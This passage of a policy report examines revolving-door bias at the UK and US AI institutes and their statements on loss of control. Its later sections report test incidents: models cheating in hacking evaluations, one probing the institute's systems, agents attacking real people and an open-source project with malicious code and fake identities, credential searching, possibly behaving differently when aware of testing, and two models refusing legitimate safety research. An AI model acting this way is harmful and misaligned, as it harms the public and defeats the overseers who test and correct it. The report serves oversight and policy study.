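The 12.6% and 17.6% increases are relative. An examiner who grants 60 of 100 applications from other firms would grant about 68 to 71 of 100 comparable applications from a future employer, or eight to 11 more. Reading the figures as percentage points would overstate the effect by more than half. Tabakovic and Wollmann also give the increase as 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, which would bring the examiner to between 68 and 72 grants. The two results differ slightly because the examiners they studied had a starting rate somewhat above 60%.

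An innocent explanation is possible. Examiners might simply like firms that do good work, approve more of their applications and later apply to work there. Several other results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms they never joined in the same postal area as their future employer. With controls for both examiner and city, the difference was about five percentage points.
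- The favour to future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

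Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the researchers could not see what examiners were thinking. The setting also makes favouritism easy, because individual examiners make the decisions and supervisors mostly approve them without much checking.

Examiners who later left granted patents that received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, excluding patents granted to future or likely employers. The prospect of a private job may therefore have encouraged examiners to do better work in general but to favour firms that might hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann are wary of reading much into this difference in citations. They also warn against treating their results as a case for cooling-off periods, which might discourage talented people from becoming examiners or reduce the effort of those who do.

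### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

SEC trial lawyers who left for private practice were, on the whole, no softer than those who stayed. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 103 of them had joined law firms. Because 93% of the cases settled, wins and losses were a poor measure of toughness, so the researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

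SEC lawyers who left for law firms had obtained higher damages than all the other lawyers in cases that involved damages, but their cases were not significantly different in how often they led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended companies against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose new firms were in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those whose firms were in the top quarter had obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Firms that knew the SEC well were apparently hiring its tougher lawyers.

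Able lawyers might both win bigger cases and get better jobs, whatever their motives. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for lawyers' education and experience, and the results held. They also found some signs of favour-seeking. Lawyers based in Washington who went to specialist firms were associated with fewer criminal proceedings, and defence firms that employed many former SEC lawyers faced lower damages.

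This does not contradict the patent study, because no lawyer in the sample joined a law firm that they had faced in court, so the researchers could not test for leniency towards an actual future employer. They also could not see investigations that the SEC dropped without charges, and quietly dropping a case would be the easiest way to do someone a favour. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, a watchdog's investigator accepted the findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

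The evidence on bank supervisors is broader but less precise. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of them moved between regulators and industry each year. Moves in both directions rose when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more supervisors to leave for industry when enforcement was weak. The researchers thought the pattern fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people gain knowledge at a regulator that banks will pay for.

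However, the research compared states and periods, not individual decisions. A bank facing many investigations needs people who understand the rules, so it might hire more supervisors in a strict year even if a few of those it hired had been lenient to it. People who post detailed CVs online may also be more interested in changing jobs than those who don't.

More recently, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report that regulators who have worked in both government and industry enforce more strictly and handle more complex rules than their colleagues. They interpret this as a way of signalling competence to employers.

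Departures can harm an agency even if the people who leave were strict. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started work in bank regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated staff left soonest. Makkai and Braithwaite found that tougher nursing-home inspectors were more likely to leave than softer ones. An agency could therefore become more lenient over time without any of its officials changing their behaviour.

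### What companies gain from hiring officials

Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, studied companies that needed approval from the US Department of Agriculture for genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Companies with career ties to a department official did better while the official still worked there, but the advantage disappeared once the official had moved to the company. This suggests that the companies gained from influence inside the department rather than from the expertise they later hired. Companies with worse records were more likely to form these ties, perhaps because they had more reason to seek influence.

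Emery and Faccio mapped the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions and found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the job within the previous two years. They think this is because former regulators bring useful knowledge. But the simpler contracts signed after such appointments were also more likely to be renegotiated, at greater cost to the government.

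Inside knowledge can also undermine a regulator. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) recounts how KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, hired people from the American board that inspects auditors, and these recruits tipped off the firm about the board's inspection plans. Such leaks make inspections less useful even when inspectors are strict. An AI company that knew which attacks government testers planned to try could train its model to resist those attacks and leave other weaknesses in place. Changing the tests after senior testers leave would be a better protection than a ban on lobbying, which would not stop this.

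### What can transfer to the AI institutes

The effect of the revolving door varies even among ordinary regulators. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) makes this point by contrasting studies of different agencies. The AI institutes differ even more from these regulators, because they issue no licences, deal with few companies and produce few comparable results. Research on other regulators can therefore suggest what to look for, but it does not measure bias at either institute.

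Leniency is harder to see at AI institutes because they don't issue licences. Researchers can count the patents an examiner grants, but a tester who favoured a company might stop an attack a day early or describe a serious fault as moderate. Each of these choices would matter less to the company than a patent does to an inventor, so the company might have less reason to reward it. But a mild government report just before a share sale could be worth a great deal.

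Credit-rating agencies may be a closer comparison than the patent office because their analysts, like staff at AI institutes, publish judgements about companies but don't license them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, cited by Tabakovic and Wollmann, found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for. The effect was modest, about a tenth of the normal spread in ratings. But rating agencies are private businesses, and their analysts answer to the market as well as to managers.

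The small number of likely employers could make AI testers more lenient or less. Patent examiners could choose from many law firms and still favoured the ones that hired them. A tester with only three or four likely employers has more to lose by offending any one of them. But those companies also compete for people who can break models, so a tester who embarrasses one may impress the others. Examiners were also generous to likely employers in general, so AI testers who would be happy to work at any frontier developer might be slightly lenient towards all of them. This would be very difficult to detect, because comparing the results for OpenAI's and Google's models would not reveal it.

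The small number of models evaluated is the biggest obstacle to measuring this effect at AI institutes. The UK institute had evaluated roughly 30 by the end of 2025. Suppose that each had one serious hidden fault, and that half of the test teams included someone from the company that made the model. If these teams performed like the SEC's, the teams without a company connection would find about five of their 15 faults, and the teams with one would find two or three. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, a researcher would need about 135 faulty models in each group. The many tests within a single evaluation do not count as independent evidence because they share the same team and model.

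The people also differ in why they changed jobs. An accountant who moves from Deloitte to the SEC is usually making an ordinary career change, while some AI researchers left companies because of disagreements over safety. Before applying the SEC result to AI institute staff, researchers would need to know why those staff left their companies, as well as where they had worked.

With those reservations, the accounting study is the most useful guide for the institutes, because the reviewers it examined had to look for faults in former colleagues' technical work. It suggests keeping recruits away from their former employer's models for longer than the usual year, perhaps for three to five years. A researcher who left DeepMind in late 2023 would only now be reaching the start of that range. This would be difficult for a small institute. Toynbee doubts that even the SEC, which had more than 250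 accountants to choose from, could easily impose a fixed cut-off. An institute with two people who understand a company's models may prefer to let a recruit help design the test but have someone else decide how serious the results are.

The institutes could also start collecting evidence like the corrected accounts that made the SEC study possible. Whenever a serious fault comes to light after a model's release, the institute could check whether its testers had looked for that fault before release, whether they had found it, and whether any of them had worked for the developer. One institute would take years to gather enough cases, but national institutes that kept records in the same way could pool theirs.

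## What each institute has said about loss of control

The two AI institutes have each made too few comparable decisions for a study like those of accountants and patent examiners. But both have published their priorities and some of their results, so we can compare their statements about loss of control with events at the time. The UK institute has written about the subject every year since 2023, in much more direct language over time. The US center's tasks covered loss of control in 2024, but the mission it received in June 2025 does not mention the subject.

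### How to recognise an independent finding

An institute independent of AI companies should sometimes publish findings that contradict or go beyond a developer's own report on a model, and one independent of ministers should sometimes publish findings awkward for their policies.

General warnings about AI are a poor test of an institute's independence from companies. Developers lose little when an official says that future AI could become uncontrollable, and some developers' own leaders say the same. Developers have more to lose from a critical finding about a model they are trying to sell.

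Agreement with a developer is also weak evidence of influence, because both sides may be right. Suppose most of a developer's safety claims are true, so an independent institute would agree with 80% of them, while an institute under the developer's influence would agree with 95%. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely should raise the chance of influence only to 54% after seeing the institute agree once, or lower it to 20% if the institute disagrees instead.

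Timing can help explain why an institute's statements change. If staff background matters most, the statements should change as people from AI companies arrive and leave. If company positions matter most, they should follow the developers' statements, and if government policy matters most, they should change when ministers or presidents do. If the institute is responding to evidence, they may change after new test results and incidents, whoever is in charge.

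### British statements from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 DSIT, the British government's science department, wrote in its founding paper for the institute that "some experts" were concerned about humanity losing control of advanced systems, perhaps catastrophically and permanently. The department's own claim was that people's ability to develop powerful systems already outpaced their ability to make them safe.

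AISI began to set out its own research on the subject in August 2024. It said it was planning safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. Geoffrey Irving had joined from Google DeepMind four months earlier and at first advised mostly on safety cases. This is probably the clearest sign in the British record that a company recruit influenced what the institute studied.

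The UK institute continued to work on loss of control after ministers changed "safety" to "security" in its name in February 2025. Twenty-five days after the change, it published its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". A month later it released RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Self-replication could lead to loss of control because an operator who switches off one copy of a model may not be able to find the others. The institute found that models could complete many of the separate steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

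People with no history at AI companies were also raising loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In October 2025 McCallum said that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, and that MI5 was thinking about autonomous systems that might evade human control. He also said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

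The briefing distinguishes two ways of losing control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because it works too fast or because competitors are automating more. In the active kind, AI systems undermine people's control, either because someone designed them to or because their goals differ from what their developers intended. Most of the institute's published research concerns the active kind, which safety researchers at frontier developers also tend to study.

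The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 made a limited claim about active loss of control. As the House of Lords Library quotes it, "some of the capabilities" that models would need to evade human control were improving. This claim does not cover how fast they would improve or whether models would use them. The Library adds that experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. The day before the report appeared, Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, told Parliament that the possibility of loss of control "warrants close attention". The institute and its minister therefore held similar positions, and neither predicted a catastrophe.

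### The institute's own incident

In 2026 the institute began to report worrying behaviour in named models. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four frontier models, working as coding assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage research on AI safety. The testers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to help with the research.

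In later tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also warned that good results did not prove models would never undermine safety work, because it had tested only a few scenarios and the models might have behaved differently if they knew they were being tested.

On 21 July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In one test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. AISI said the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

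A much more serious incident followed a week later, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes one hacking challenge that the institute had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agents had internet access, and staff had turned off some of the models' safety filters to see what the models could do. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

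Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The agents used versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that neither company sold. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the AI Security Institute documented 19 such actions.

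The institute published its account seven days after finding the problem. This was awkward for ministers, because a government laboratory was admitting that its own test had targeted members of the public. But the people targeted might have disclosed the incident themselves, so the institute had a practical reason to be open as well as a principled one.

Before the incident, the institute knew that a model had reached outside its systems in an earlier test, yet it still gave later agents internet access without watching them closely enough to stop them. Former company researchers may have brought a relaxed idea of what makes a test safe with them from industry. But a university tester following the field's usual practice could have made the same mistake, and the institute has not said who designed the test.

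### How ministers responded in September

Narayan told Parliament on 7 September that all the incidents had happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said that some tests were impossible to complete as instructed, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation and still acted as though this were true after they reached the real internet. He added that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

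That may be true, but it is not very comforting, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had failed to use those measures properly despite their unusual expertise. Narayan also said that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards, so meeting those standards was evidently not enough. He warned that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if AI's capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling it.

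The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan said ministers would consider whether to strengthen the rules on autonomous systems, but he announced no new legal duty for frontier developers. Burnham also took questions about AI in the Commons after Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security".

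### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute's strongest statement on loss of control is its four-page letter to Burnham. The institute says the letter was written by its directors, Henry de Zoete, a founder and political adviser, and Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant. Neither had ever worked for a frontier developer. They will have relied on their technical staff, some of whom came from AI companies, but the letter suggests that former company safety researchers are not the only people in government who are alarmed.

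One of the letter's main concerns is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes the letter as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

The letter also gives figures for the pace of progress, reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five.

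These figures measure skill, so they support the claim that capabilities are advancing quickly much better than the claim that people may lose control. They do not show whether a model would resist correction or whether people could stop it if it did. For the claim about control, the letter relies more on the limitations of current safety methods.

Burnham read the authors' conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is much more cautious than Hubinger's estimate, but it gives no probability or date and is nearly impossible to prove wrong.

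The main change since the founding paper of 2023 is that a view once attributed to "some experts" is now introduced with "we believe". The claim that safety methods are falling behind is no stronger than it was three years earlier, when DSIT stated it as a fact. The government had already conceded a great deal at the start, so the letter was not a sudden conversion.

Burnham's conclusion was firmer than the institute's. He told the committee that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", though he also said it was not "all doom". The passage he read out contains a warning but no proposal for a law or a pause, so the policy that followed was his own choice.

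Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out that policy. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants four guarantees:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
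- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. None of this gives the institute a legal right to test a model. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies building the most powerful AI. The government has still not passed such a law, so a warning that control may fail is awkward for it.

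In other ways the letter suited the prime minister. He asked the institute to publish it, and it gave official backing to the policy he announced the same day. Because the government wanted people to read the letter, it is weak evidence that the institute is independent of ministers. The institute would provide stronger evidence by criticising the Manchester Compact just as bluntly if the final text is too weak.

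The letter is also weak evidence about the institute's independence from AI companies, because some company leaders hold similar views. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. His office said his concern about AI developing with little or no human involvement came from both the institute and the heads of the companies. Amodei has outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The companies could have influenced the institute, or the institute could have reached the same view by testing the same models.

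The institute also has its own interest in warning of danger, because organisations that do so often receive money and influence to deal with it. Its staff could respond to that incentive whether they came from OpenAI or the Treasury. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, defending against cyber-attacks and protecting public services.

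Three days after the letter's date, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and stated that "alignment is not solved".

### GPT-6 Astra: the developer's account and the institute's

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI gave its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document about the model's safety, which stated that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The card also has a section on the UK institute's tests, so readers can compare OpenAI's account with the institute's.

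OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them in a simulation. Another AI system flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The institute ran a harder test, putting Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It then watched for attacks on open-source software projects outside the challenge.

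| | OpenAI's test | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary coding work | Difficult hacking challenges |
| Astra's serious misbehaviour | 34 of 54,218 runs (0.06%) | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| With an explicit rule against using the internet | Not part of the test | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Compared with earlier OpenAI models | About half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 73 cases | More frequent |

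The last row matters most because it shows the institute going beyond the developer's report. The card's section on the institute's tests describes Astra writing malicious code and inventing identities to deceive developers, but does not compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models. The institute published that comparison itself on 28 September, 25 days after the card, and its result on this kind of task conflicted with OpenAI's claim of improvement. That same month, the White House interrupted the institute's access to new American models, which gave the institute good reason to avoid annoying the companies.

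Both sets of results could be correct, because a model can behave better on average and worse in an unusual situation. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's tasks had resembled the institute's, a 12% rate of attacks would have produced six or seven cases among the 54,218. Those would be easy to miss when the total was falling from 73 to 34. The institute contributed by choosing a situation that would reveal a problem an average can hide.

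OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing the institute's account of the attacks in its own document and for admitting that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. On 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish. A reader of the card could see that Astra still had problems, but not that this one had become more common.

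The institute also published results that favoured OpenAI. Telling Astra explicitly to stay off the internet made attacks about thirty times rarer, and the institute found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. So the worst result depended partly on the absence of an instruction that a careful operator would normally give. In many runs, Astra requested the user's permission, then sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. This resembles passive loss of control, because no person was there to answer the request.

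The biggest uncertainty is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it was sure nothing was real, the results would be much less worrying. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside the limits set for them.

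The institute and OpenAI could also share an error here, because both used AI models to simulate the computer systems that Astra was dealing with. If Astra behaves differently when another model is inventing the replies, both sets of results could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. A test on real but isolated computers would be a better check than a third simulation.

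One case is not enough to establish a pattern, but the institute has also disagreed with Anthropic about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. Its hacking tests of Mythos Preview mostly matched Anthropic's account. This mix of agreement and disagreement is roughly what one would expect from an independent tester of companies whose safety reports are usually accurate but sometimes incomplete.

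### What happened to the subject in the United States

The American institute had broader tasks in 2024 than it has now. In a national security memorandum that October, President Biden told it to test whether frontier models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to test whether they could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, two tasks closely related to loss of control.

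In November and December 2024, the US and UK institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They measured the models' abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. A model would need to be good at software and AI development to help build its successor.

When the center was renamed CAISI in June 2025, its new mission gave examples of "demonstrable risks" that match the first part of Biden's list but omit the two tasks related to loss of control. These are only examples, so the mission doesn't forbid other work. But a center this small is likely to spend its money on the risks its mission names.

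The Trump administration dropped loss of control from the center's named risks but kept narrower versions of it, as a foreign threat and as an engineering problem. The center's mission includes looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in AI systems made by adversaries. Fears about loss of control include a model secretly working against its user, but here the concern is that a foreign developer might have built it to do so. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave the center a supporting role in a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

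The center's public evaluations followed the new mission, with two reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In late July 2026, after the White House had halted the center's own public reports, the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The halt evidently did not prevent the release of a result that reflected well on American companies, at least when a foreign partner published it.

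The change of president, which brought a different government attitude to AI safety, explains the change in mission better than staff backgrounds or company positions do. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who had put the chance of doom from AI at about 50%, worked at the center both before and after Trump took office. Anthropic was still warning about AI four months after the mission changed, when David Sacks accused it of fear-mongering.

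The incidents of 2026 have not visibly changed the center's mission, and its page still gives the same three examples of risks. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had demanded urgent action to understand the Hugging Face attack and prevent similar ones, and that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI.

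However, the word "demonstrable" in the mission now supports work on loss of control, because agents have attacked real organisations against their operators' wishes. The center could take up the subject under its existing mission if the White House let it.

### What changed just before each institute did

The four main turning points in the two records have different likely causes.

| What changed in the public record | What had changed shortly before |
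|---|---|
| The UK institute plans safety cases on loss of control, August 2024 | Irving joined in April; Labour took office in July |
| The UK institute keeps the subject after its renaming, March 2025 | Ministers had announced a narrower list of risks in February |
| The US mission leaves the subject out, June 2025 | Trump took office in January |
| The UK institute's warnings become stronger, August to December 2026 | The summer's incidents; Burnham took office in July |

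Staff background works best as an explanation for the first of these turning points. It may also help explain the second, because researchers who already cared about loss of control had a reason to keep studying it under a new name. Government policy explains the American change. The last turning point is the hardest to explain, because the incidents happened in the same month that the new prime minister took office.

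The timing counts against the idea that recruits from AI companies were the main source of the British warnings. The warnings grew stronger after Irving, the best-known safety researcher the institute had hired from a company, announced that he was leaving, when one might have expected them to soften. But he stayed on as an adviser, so he could still have influenced them.

Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions department in the week before the letter. Woollacott reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks would have made any government more receptive to warnings about AI. But they are evidence of misuse and have little bearing on loss of control, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a department has not lost control of it.

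The UK institute's much larger budget lets it study loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, so the number of reports each country's institute has published is weak evidence of how independent it is. But budget does not explain why a subject disappeared from a written mission. Access also affects the comparison, because an institute can contradict a system card only if it has tested the model. Astra is a good case partly because OpenAI gave the institute access before release.

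The most serious gap in this evidence is that it leaves out confidential work. Staff at the US center may have written for officials about the Hugging Face attack in terms as strong as De Zoete and Burnikell's, and the public would not know.
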